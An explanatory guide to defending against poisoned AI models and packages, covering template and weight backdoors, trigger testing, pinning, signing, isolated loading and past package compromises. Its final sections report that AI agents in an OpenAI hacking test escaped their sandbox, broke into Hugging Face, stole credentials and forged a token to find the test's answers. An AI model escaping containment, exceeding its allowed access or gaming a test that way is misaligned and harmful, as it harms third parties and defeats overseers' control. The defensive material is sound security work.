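There seems to be no public report of criminals uploading a model with backdoored weights to a model hub. PoisonGPT and similar models were demonstrations. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such criminal uploads exist, since few people examine weights and a backdoor's effects can look like ordinary errors.

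Still, most criminals probably have little reason to put a backdoor in a model's weights. Fogel and colleagues rate poisoning a model through training as taking many resources and changing its template as taking few. A thief who wants passwords can also use a pickle file or remote code, neither of which depends on how the model behaves. A weight backdoor would better suit an attacker who can wait years for results, such as an intelligence agency that wants flaws in a particular kind of software.

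### Reading and comparing templates

Templates are much easier to check than weights. As Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* points out, they are deterministic and anyone can read them. A team can check one like this:

1. Extract the template from the file that the team will load. Pillar Security warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one.
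2. Compare it line by line with the template from the model's original publisher. Repackagers sometimes fix genuine bugs, but each difference needs an explanation.
3. Look for conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message. Conditions normally depend on things like who wrote a message or whether the model has tools. Fixed instructions, web addresses and commands also need a close look.
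4. Run the template on a few sample conversations and read the full text that the model would receive.
5. Save the approved template and load the model with it. In llama.cpp, the --chat-template-file option does this, as ThreatRoundup notes.

A trusted language model can help explain a long template, but it shouldn't replace the comparison, because a malicious template might contain text meant to mislead the model.

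Many model files also share the same chat template, so there are far fewer templates to review than files. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files. A team that keeps fingerprints of the templates it has approved would rarely need to read a new one. A hub could have people review all the existing templates, then each new one as it appears.

For GGUF files, the team should also check for extra data after the weights. The header gives the starting point of the weights and the position of each tensor, so the calculation is:

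extra data = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor)

The result should be close to zero. For the first Mir2k model, it would have been about 12 million bytes. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, checks the template and the extra data, and 黃 reports that it doesn't need to download the whole model. KIberblick suggests reading the tool's code and running it in isolation, since it was only two days old at the time.

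A team shouldn't rely on Hugging Face's virus scan to find harm in chat templates and weights. According to KIberblick, the scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

### Testing for hidden behaviour

Tests should use the exact quantized file, template and loading program that the team will use in production. The main difficulty is finding the trigger. If each test prompt independently contains it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 prompts:

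| How often the trigger appears | Chance of meeting it at least once |
|---|---|
| In 1 prompt out of 20 | Almost 100% |
| In 1 out of 1,000 | 63% |
| In 1 out of 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The timdedid trigger, "What is", would have appeared in almost any test. A random string of characters almost certainly wouldn't.

A targeted backdoor needs a trigger that its victims are likely to use, so the team can start by testing prompts that include the company's name, its products and internal terms, future dates, and the programming libraries it relies on. If the model came from a repackager, the team can give the same prompts to the original and compare the answers. Quantization also changes some answers, so the useful signs are new links, commands, security flaws, or a sudden change in quality when one phrase is added. For an agent, the team should record the tool calls as well as the text.

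### Limiting what the model may do

Limits on a model's permissions help even if every test misses the backdoor. A model that summarises contracts doesn't need a terminal, and an agent that does need one can run on a disposable virtual machine without access to anyone's real accounts. The program around the model should enforce these limits, because a hidden instruction can override a request in the prompt.

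Commands that download software, change permissions or send data outside the company should require a person's approval. Requiring approval for every minor step would make this check less effective, because people soon stop reading the requests. Code from a model needs the same review as code from an unknown contributor, and nobody should paste a command from a model into a terminal without understanding it.

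The simplest way to limit what a backdoor can do is to restrict the outputs that the surrounding program accepts. If an email-sorting program accepts only six topic names from the model, a backdoor can send an email to the wrong folder, but it can't give anyone a link or a command.

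## Pinning, copying, signing and isolating models

When a team checks a model's publisher, code, template and behaviour, it checks only one version, and later downloads may contain different files. The team therefore also needs to control which files reach its machines and what a malicious file could steal there. Pinning is the easiest control and usually comes first. Keeping internal copies, verifying signatures and loading new models in isolation take more work.

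### Official guidance

Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US have published joint guidance on AI supply chains. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), the March 2026 edition revises and expands an earlier one.

In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (copy published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre), the agencies advise organisations to check a model when they retrieve it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. They recommend weights-only formats, which they say rarely have significant downsides. They also advise keeping a registry of the exact model versions the organisation has verified, tested and approved, and putting each new version through the same checks.

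The guidance is short and covers everything from training data to hardware, so it has little detail on any one control. The agencies recommend quarantining outside data on isolated systems until someone has tested it, but they don't extend this advice to models, where it makes at least as much sense because some models run code. The guidance doesn't mention a waiting period for new releases, and it leaves each organisation to decide which measures matter most.

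### Pinning to a commit hash

Pinning takes one extra argument in the loading call. The model and the hash here are invented:

```python
# Not pinned: loads whatever is on the main branch today
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-org/email-sorter")

# Pinned: loads one exact version
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-org/email-sorter",
    revision="9b1c6f0e2d7a48530c4be19f6a2d83e75b10f4c8",
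)
```

The call that loads the tokenizer and chat template needs the same hash.

Pinning a model to a branch or a tag isn't safe, since whoever controls the repository can move a tag like v1.0.0 to different files. Bandit, a free tool that looks for security mistakes in Python code, has a check called B615 that flags Hugging Face downloads that specify a branch, a tag or no version. A team can run it on every code change, which is more reliable than expecting everyone to remember the rule.

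Pinning protects a team from anyone who later takes over the publisher's account, and from an attacker who registers an abandoned namespace. It doesn't protect against anything already in the pinned version. It also covers only the repository named in the call. If an adapter fetches its base model from another repository, the base model needs its own pin. So do a model's Python files if they are in another repository, and Transformers has a separate setting for this, `code_revision`.

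Even within one repository, Transformers may not load every file from the same commit. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that the library converts the requested revision into an exact commit and tries to use it for the later steps, but doesn't enforce this everywhere. The function snapshot_download is stricter because it settles on one commit and then downloads everything from it. A cautious team can download a snapshot by its commit hash and load the model from that folder.

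The main drawback of pinning is that the team stops receiving fixes automatically. Someone has to notice that a new version exists, decide whether it is worth having, and check it. *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security*, from the model-hosting company Baseten, argues that pinning isn't always necessary and recommends it mainly for models with remote code, for performance tests, and where security rules demand it. That seems too narrow. Anything in production should have a pin, because the Mir2k models needed no remote code and still became dangerous when the attacker changed their chat templates.

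### Keeping an internal copy

A pinned model still comes from the hub, so a program that needs to download it will fail if the publisher deletes the repository or the hub goes down. A team can avoid this by copying each approved version to its own storage and having production machines load it from there. If the team also blocks those machines from reaching the hub, nobody can load an unapproved model from it by accident.

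A caching proxy forwards requests to the hub and saves what comes back, so unlike an approved copy, it may fetch an attacker's new version when a program requests the main branch. A proxy controls what people load only if it refuses anything unapproved. It also shouldn't fall back to the public hub when it can't find a model, because that would allow dependency confusion.

Internal copies take up storage, but they can help additional model servers start faster. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compares ways of delivering models in KServe, a program for running models on Kubernetes. By default, KServe downloads the model again whenever it starts another copy of the server, which took about 41 minutes for a 140 GB model. When Kliukovkin packaged the model as a container image, which each machine can keep, starting another copy took 11.7 seconds.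 The first delivery was slower, at 76 minutes instead of 39, because the machine had to write the files to disk and then unpack them. The tests used storage next to the server, so downloads from a public hub would probably take longer.

Staff time is the larger expense, because someone has to handle requests for new models. If approval takes three weeks, developers will download models to their laptops instead of waiting.

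Someone at the company also has to watch for models that the hub removes as malicious, because the removal doesn't affect internal copies.

### Waiting before admitting new releases

A team can also refuse any version that is less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that somebody else discovers the problem first. How well this works depends on how long malicious files stay up:

| Case | Time until discovery or removal | Would seven days have been enough? |
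|---|---|---|
| Backdoored axios package | Three hours at most | Yes |
| Models made by the ARTEX agent | Less than a day | Yes |
| Mir2k's poisoned templates | One or two days | Yes |
| Fake Qwen2 test models | Weeks, for the earliest ones | Probably not for those |
| The two models ReversingLabs reported | More than eight months | No |

Suppose that every two days, somebody finds half of the malicious uploads still on the hub. The share that survives a wait of *w* days is then 2^(−*w*/2):

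- 3 days: 35%
- 7 days: 9%
- 14 days: 0.8%

The halving time is invented, and the real pattern has a longer tail, as the last two rows of the table show. But the first week of waiting probably brings most of the benefit, and waiting several months would be inconvenient for little gain.

If everyone waited before using new uploads, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, but the hub's scanners and security researchers would still examine the uploads right away. A patient attacker is a bigger problem, because a script that fetches its payload from an outside server can do nothing suspicious for two weeks before the attacker switches the payload on.

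The team should count the days from when it first saw the commit, since a publisher can fake the commit's date. It should review security fixes at once instead of waiting. A team that held back Transformers 5.3.0 for a week would have left a known flaw in place for that time.

### The internal server as a shared dependency

If every team in a company loads models from one internal server, that server is a shared dependency. An attacker who can write to it can reach all the teams through an address they trust. The server software can also have vulnerabilities, as the flaws found in a package proxy in July 2026 showed.

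The company can limit the damage by allowing only a few people, or one automated process, to add models. The machine that downloads from the hub should be separate from the one that serves approved copies, and neither should hold credentials for production systems. Production machines can also check each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents that changes if even one byte changes, against a list of approved hashes stored elsewhere. An attacker who replaced a model on the server would then also have to alter the list.

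### How model signing works

A team can make its own list of hashes for models it has already approved. For a new model, it needs the publisher's list and evidence that the list came from the publisher, both of which signing provides.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation. When a publisher uses OMS with Sigstore, a free signing service, the process works like this:

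1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration, tokenizer and code. It can split very large files into pieces to save time.
2. The tool writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. The publisher logs in with an account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
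4. The tool signs the manifest with the key, which it never needs again. It records the signature in a public log that only allows additions, and the publisher uploads the signature alongside the model.
5. Before loading the model, the team's verification tool checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is the one the team expects for this model.
6. The tool computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differ, it refuses to load the model.

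A publisher who keeps a signing key for years risks having it stolen and used to sign malicious files. The temporary key reduces that risk. OMS also supports long-lived keys and ordinary certificates, which suit companies that can't connect to Sigstore.

In step 5, the team has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept. Anyone can open an account and sign a model, so a tool that accepts any valid signature would also accept an attacker's.

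Nearly all the time needed to sign a model goes to hashing its files. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) hashed and signed a 48 GB model in 2.2 seconds on a powerful server. A 262 GB model took 158 seconds because it no longer fit in the server's memory, and the largest model, at 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes. Verification added about six milliseconds to the hashing time.

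How much time hashing adds for the team downloading a model depends on when its software computes the hashes. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the file is safe. A criminal can sign a malicious model, and an honest publisher can sign one without knowing that somebody poisoned it during training. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that users can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its publisher made it. The eight agencies similarly note that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

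CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is true only if the people who download the model verify it properly. They can get this wrong in several ways.

Letting a model load when its signature is missing defeats the check, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. Kliukovkin therefore argues that verification must fail closed, meaning that any error stops the model from loading. A setting that only prints a warning gives no protection, though it may help a team find out how many of its models would fail before it starts enforcing the rule. Failing closed does let an attacker who can tamper with the files keep the service from starting, but that is better than running the attacker's model.

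Another mistake is to check who signed the model but not which model it is. The attacker could substitute an older version with a known problem, or a different model from the same publisher, and the signature would still be valid. The team's rule should therefore specify the model's name and, if possible, its version.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded when the publisher had signed only the weights, because the attacker could still change the templates and configuration. Signing the whole release prevents this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so. The verification tool should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, or an attacker could add a Python file alongside genuine weights.

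CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. Without the second check, somebody with access to the disk could change the files in between without being detected.

### The case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers are already exploiting weaknesses in the supply chain for open models, and that model hubs should therefore start signing models now. They cite, for example, the 2023 discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload malicious models under other people's names.

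Meiklejohn and colleagues don't expect technology to prevent most of these attacks, because decades of security research have failed to stop malware and deception. They concentrate instead on making attacks visible. Their approach is based on Certificate Transparency, which followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can spot one that nobody at the site requested. Likewise, a model's publisher could watch Sigstore's log for signatures it didn't make. The log also lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, which would make it harder for a compromised hub to send a special version to one victim.

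Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are changing too quickly, and that the protections add too much overhead. They answer the overhead objection well with their timings. They also suggest that the hubs should handle the protections instead of every machine-learning library, which is a sensible answer to the concern about changing tools. Their response on urgency is weaker. Most of the planted models known so far came from accounts with no connection to the real publisher, and a signature would help against these only if users had insisted on one from the right source. The strongest reason for signing is that attackers can take over a trusted source, which checks on the publisher don't catch.

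Their paper also covers a form of provenance, or verifiable history, in which a publisher could commit to its list of training data and later prove that an item was or wasn't on the list without revealing the rest. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds. But the publisher could still commit to a false list, and proving that a large model came from the listed data isn't yet practical.

### How far signing is used in 2026

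Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with keys that they manage themselves. Studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of models on the hub had signed commits. Few people used signatures for Python packages on PyPI either, and many of those signatures couldn't be verified. PyPI dropped them in 2023.

The newer tools are meant to spare publishers from managing keys. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF also describes work with Google's Kaggle to sign models automatically on upload. It lists Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted the format but elsewhere calls the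 work a prototype, so automatic signing may not be routine there yet.

No one seems to have published a count of how many models on Hugging Face have an OMS signature. Verification lags behind signing. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that people still had to set up signature checks on downloads by hand, and that the proposal to build them into KServe was under review. Nguyen and colleagues' survey of real Python code found no common habit of checking a model's publisher.

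Signing also leaves a gap for people who run models on their own machines. The original developer signs the full-precision weights, but most of these people download a quantized GGUF file that somebody else made from those weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. They examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough information to do this. One reason is that the GGUF format has no field for the computer setup used in the conversion.

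Quantized model files can sometimes be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight from four Qwen repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common format they tested. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact treatment of each tensor, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on ordinary PC processors.

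A signature from the person who quantized the model doesn't show that the file is safe, because a dishonest repackager can sign a backdoored file. A team can instead verify the original developer's signature and quantize the model itself, though that doesn't stop the quantization attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated.

### Loading new models in isolation

An isolated first load assumes that the model might be malicious and gives it nothing to steal. The team can do it like this:

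1. Download the chosen commit on one machine without loading it. Record the hashes and verify any signature.
2. Copy the files to a disposable virtual machine that has no credentials, no shared folders and no outbound network access. The block should come from outside the virtual machine, because malicious code inside it could change the settings there.
3. Scan the files, then load the model with the library version that production uses. Log any attempt to connect to the network.
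4. If the weights are in pickle format, convert them to safetensors and test the result.
5. Copy out only the new weights. Take the configuration and chat template from the original download, after somebody has reviewed them, in case malicious code altered the copies on the virtual machine.
6. Delete the virtual machine and add the approved files to the internal store.

The conversion is worth doing in-house. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that attacks have also targeted services that convert models to safer formats.

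Using a disposable virtual machine also gets rid of leftover files. In September 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described a minor flaw in Transformers. One function saved a repository's Python file to disk before checking whether the developer had allowed remote code. The file didn't run without permission, and version 5.17.0 fixed the problem. Kemerer (2026), who wrote the notice, advised users to inspect or clear the folder where such files collect. If the team deletes the virtual machine after each test, that folder is deleted with it.

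Isolation prevents a payload that runs during loading from stealing passwords or spreading to other machines, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights. If the model needs remote code, production has to run that code too. The code might do nothing malicious during an isolated test because it can't reach the attacker's server, then steal real data in production. The production machine should therefore also have few credentials and a short list of permitted connections.

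A small model may need only an ordinary virtual machine for isolated testing, but a large one needs an expensive GPU server that sits idle between tests. Some teams will only load the weights in isolation and leave the full performance tests for later. This still isolates the conversion, which is the most dangerous step.

### An account takeover on day 30

Suppose a team's server downloads an email-sorting model by name every night and loads it. The weights are in a pickle file, which the library opens without protection, as flair did. On the afternoon of day 30, an attacker takes over the publisher's account and uploads a version that steals credentials when it loads. The hub removes the malicious version on the morning of day 33, and the publisher restores the old one.

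| Control | What happens | Does the team notice? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The malicious version loads on three nights | Probably not |
| Pinning to the day-1 hash | The server keeps loading the day-1 version | No, but it isn't harmed |
| Approved internal copy | The server keeps loading the approved version | No, but it isn't harmed |
| Seven-day wait | The hub removes the new version before the team can admit it | Perhaps, when the version disappears |
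| Signing with an identity separate from the hub account | Verification fails on the first night and the model doesn't load | Yes |
| Signing through the hub account | The attacker's version has a valid signature and loads | Probably not |
| Isolated first load and conversion | The payload runs but finds no credentials and can't connect to anything | Yes, if the team logs blocked connections |

Without any controls, the server goes back to the clean version on night 33. Anyone who inspects the model on day 40 will find nothing wrong with it, but the stolen credentials may still work. The best evidence would be the commit hashes in the download cache.

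A pin works here only until it is changed. Some teams use a program that updates their pins whenever a new version appears. If that program ran on day 31, it would replace the good hash with the attacker's, so pin updates need a person's approval or at least a waiting period.

The two signing rows differ in which identity the publisher chooses to sign with. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm the publisher's identity to Sigstore, since publishers have to log in to the hub anyway. Signing would then take almost no effort, so many more people would probably do it. But an attacker who has taken over the hub account could also sign as the publisher. The log would record the false signature, and an alert publisher might notice it within hours, but the team's server would already have accepted the model. For important models, publishers should sign with an identity that an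 attacker can't reach through the hub account.

### A model that was bad on day 1

Suppose the model already contained the malicious code when the team adopted it on day 1. The publisher discovers it on day 20 and uploads a clean version.

Pinning doesn't help, and from day 20 it prolongs the exposure. A server that downloads the model by name gets the clean version that night, but a pinned server keeps loading the malicious one until somebody changes the hash. An internal copy also stays malicious until somebody replaces it. A valid signature doesn't help either if the publisher signed the malicious version, whether deliberately or by mistake.

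A seven-day wait would have helped only if somebody had found the problem in the first week after publication. The isolated load is the most likely to help, because it happens before the model has access to any credentials, and the conversion removes the malicious pickle code even if nobody notices it. Pinning and isolated loading therefore work well together, and a small team that can adopt only two of these controls should probably choose them.

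None of these controls removes a backdoor in the model's weights. To guard against one, the team depends on its tests and on the limits it has put on what the model may do.

A team that pins or copies a model has to keep checking the version it chose. When it rechecks its list of addresses, about once a month, it can also rescan its stored files and look for newer commits, warnings or a removal. If the publisher has replaced a version without explanation, it is worth asking why.

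## Responding when a trusted package or the hub is compromised

Even a team that checks every new model can run malicious code if an attacker takes over something the team already trusts, as in a strict watering-hole attack. Attackers have repeatedly taken over Python packages that developers install alongside models. In July 2026, intruders also got into Hugging Face's systems.

### The false torchtriton package

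In late 2022, PyTorch's experimental nightly builds for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Someone registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package there. Pip, Python's installer, gave PyPI priority and installed the malicious version. This kind of attack is called dependency confusion.

PyTorch learned of the malicious package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday, December 30, and published a warning the next day. Anyone who had used pip to install the nightly build on Linux since December 25 could have received it, so the exposure lasted up to 137 hours. The stable release was safe.

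The malicious program ran only when code imported triton, which PyTorch didn't do by default. It then read environment variables, SSH keys (which let a user log in to other computers) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out through encrypted DNS queries. Firewalls often allow DNS traffic because computers need it to look up website addresses.

PyTorch's warning doesn't include the number of installations or the name of whoever found the package. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. The victims couldn't confirm this, so they still needed to replace their keys.

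### Ultralytics

In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, the YOLO package, in two waves. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first wave to the automated system that built the package on GitHub. That system reused cached files between builds, and the attackers put malicious code into the cache, so the published package contained code that wasn't in the project's source.

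Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the malicious version 8.3.41 was available for 12 hours and 24 minutes from the evening of December 4. Version 8.3.42, also malicious, came out three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for an hour. Removing the first release evidently hadn't fixed the build.

On December 7 the attackers switched to uploading directly to PyPI, using an old access token that nobody had revoked. They uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 this way, and 8.3.45 stayed up for about eight hours. In total, malicious versions were available for at least 21 hours.

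PyPI could distinguish the two methods because Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's build system upload releases using a short-lived credential. A public record shows where each release came from. The records for the first two bad versions showed that they had come through the project's real build system, so investigators knew to look for malicious code in the source or the build. The December 7 versions had no such record and no matching activity in the source code, which pointed to a stolen token.

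An installer that insisted on a record would have blocked the December 7 versions but accepted the earlier ones. Signing has the same limit.

The payload was XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, thought the number of victims might be substantial, but there seems to be no public count. Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's analysis, credits the discovery to automatic abuse detection in Google Colab, a notebook service, which flagged the activity within hours. Users also noticed unusual processor use. A program that quietly stole passwords wouldn't have produced either sign.

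### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a scanner that looks for security problems in code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system used Trivy without pinning it to a known version, and that attackers had compromised the scanner. All the build steps shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff believe the compromised scanner read those credentials and the attackers then used them to upload packages directly to PyPI.

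The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. On a machine with access to Kubernetes, it also tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a backdoor on each of the cluster's machines. Uninstalling LiteLLM didn't remove that backdoor.

Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes how this led to the malware's discovery. A plugin in a FutureSearch engineer's code editor depended on LiteLLM and installed the new version automatically. The malware started another Python process, which triggered the malware again, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. FutureSearch regards this as a bug in the malware, and without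 it the attack might have lasted much longer.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, while the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM combined is about 1,700 installs a minute.

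PyPI used these numbers to estimate how many installations were unpinned:

- Normal installations in 152 minutes: 1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000
- Share that received a bad version: 119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

PyPI gives a range of 40–50%. Like other download counts, the 119,000 includes many automated requests, so it isn't a count of victims.

LiteLLM's official container image escaped because it pinned its dependencies. People who installed the library from its source code on GitHub were also safe.

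Users who looked for advice on the project's GitHub page could have been misled. FutureSearch reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the attack, and that the owner's account closed it as "not planned". It concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the maintainer's accounts. Attackers may control a compromised project's own pages, so users should also check the package registry and what independent researchers report.

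The Trivy compromise also led to malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package, which stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal developers' credentials, use them to poison more packages, and steal more credentials from the people who install those, so a company that installs a poisoned package may then have its own packages poisoned.

### Protecting package installations

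PyPI recommends two settings for packages, similar to pinning and waiting for models. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every dependency, including indirect ones, so an installer can reject anything different. The common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a proper lock file because it records versions without hashes.

The other setting is a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore very recent releases. PyPI suggests three days. A cooldown of that length would have blocked every malicious version of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, but not necessarily torchtriton, which was up for more than five days. As with models, urgent security fixes need an exception.

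### Earlier weaknesses at Hugging Face

In 2023, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, many of them in public code. Some gave write access to repositories belonging to large organisations, so a stranger who found one could have changed those organisations' models.

In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that a malicious pickle file could take control of a service on Hugging Face that converts models from pickle to safetensors. During conversion, the file could steal the credentials of the bot that proposed converted files to model owners. An attacker could then have proposed malicious files under the bot's name. Owners would normally still have had to accept them, but a proposal from an official-looking bot is easy to trust.

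In May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone might have gained unauthorised access to some Spaces' secrets, which are credentials that a Space's owner stores so that the app can use other services. Hugging Face revoked the tokens it found among these secrets and advised users to replace their tokens.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. OpenAI's August technical report is the most detailed public account of what they obtained.

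On July 10, an agent found tokens belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the hub and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Leaked tokens were still easy to find more than two years after the 2023 discovery. In May, agents in a separate OpenAI test had used six other tokens to create a repository on the hub. OpenAI has found no link between the May activity and the July breach.

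The break-in began on July 11 with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets to show users the first few rows. This dataset caused a server to return some of its own files instead, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. About eleven hours later, agents ran their own commands by exploiting a flaw in how the servers handled templates in a dataset's configuration.

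In effect, Hugging Face was opening strangers' files on machines that held valuable credentials. A developer takes the same risk by loading an unknown pickle file on a work laptop.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They then collected:

- credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, VPN and internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services
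- a key to its private code repositories, four of which they downloaded
- material for signing access tokens, which they used to forge a token and download a 731 MB private file from a user's account
- administrator-level access to parts of its Kubernetes clusters, where they created new containers

Some of this access let the agents change things as well as read them. On July 13 they altered a private source repository, proposed a change to its code, and started the automated tests for such changes. The proposed change never reached the main code, a release or the live site.

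### What Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

The claim about packages and images is stronger, because it refers to a check of the files themselves. For models, the claim is that no evidence of tampering was found, which depends on how thorough the search was and whether the logs were complete. The difference is understandable, since the hub has millions of repositories and far fewer official packages, but the public assurance was weaker for models, which are what most people download.

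Hugging Face gave more detail on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. Apart from some operational records of search queries, the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test's challenges and solutions. The company found that no other models, datasets or Spaces, and no packages, were affected.

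The investigators based this on about 17,600 recovered actions, drawn partly from the agents' own logs. They matched these against the hub's logs, which is better evidence than either set alone. The total leaves out any actions they couldn't recover.

Hugging Face's finding is probably correct. The agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter a public model. Many developers also have older copies of popular models, so a widespread substitution would have been hard to hide for months, and nobody seems to have reported one.

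### How the accounts changed

Hugging Face first attributed the attack to an unknown AI system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported OpenAI's admission five days later. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack on July 20, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

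Early accounts of the initial access also differed from later ones. On July 16 Hugging Face described two ways of running code, through a dataset's own loading code and through a template. According to both Hugging Face's July 27 timeline and OpenAI's report, the dataset used at the start only made the server disclose files. Blocking code in uploaded files therefore wouldn't have prevented the theft of the first credentials.

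The breach also looks larger in OpenAI's report than in the first disclosure, which mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Some difference is unsurprising, because that disclosure came only three days after the agents' last recorded action, while the investigation was still under way. A team that read only the first notice would have underestimated the intruders' access, so it is worth checking an incident report again a few weeks later.

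The agents left some of the stolen data in public repositories. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that the company's researchers found two of these repositories and retrieved 510 files, including stolen ones with their contents largely intact. Criminals could have found them too, so Hugging Face had to treat the credentials as stolen even though the agents had no interest in causing damage.

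### What an intruder could have poisoned

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the July 27 timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Someone trying to poison models would have used the same access differently. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that someone could have had write access even if there was no unauthorised package. Neither company has published a full list of what the stolen credentials permitted, so the following possibilities are inferences.

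The 14 user tokens offered the simplest route. An intruder could very probably have uploaded malicious files to any repository those tokens gave write access to, without breaking into Hugging Face's servers. The number of victims would have depended on whose tokens they were, which isn't public. A new upload would have appeared in the repository's history, and anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe.

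Changing the hub's own code could have affected far more people. The agents got as far as proposing a change and running the automated tests. An intruder might have found publishing credentials in that test system, as apparently happened at LiteLLM, or persuaded an employee to accept a harmless-looking change. There is no evidence that the agents could have released code without anyone's approval.

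A malicious release of one of Hugging Face's libraries is a plausible worst case. People downloaded versions of Transformers with the attention flaw about 232 million times in a little over six months, or roughly 1.2 million times a day. If a malicious version had stayed up as long as LiteLLM's, and 46% of installations had been unpinned, the result would have been:

1,200,000 × (152 ÷ 1,440) × 0.46 ≈ 58,000 downloads

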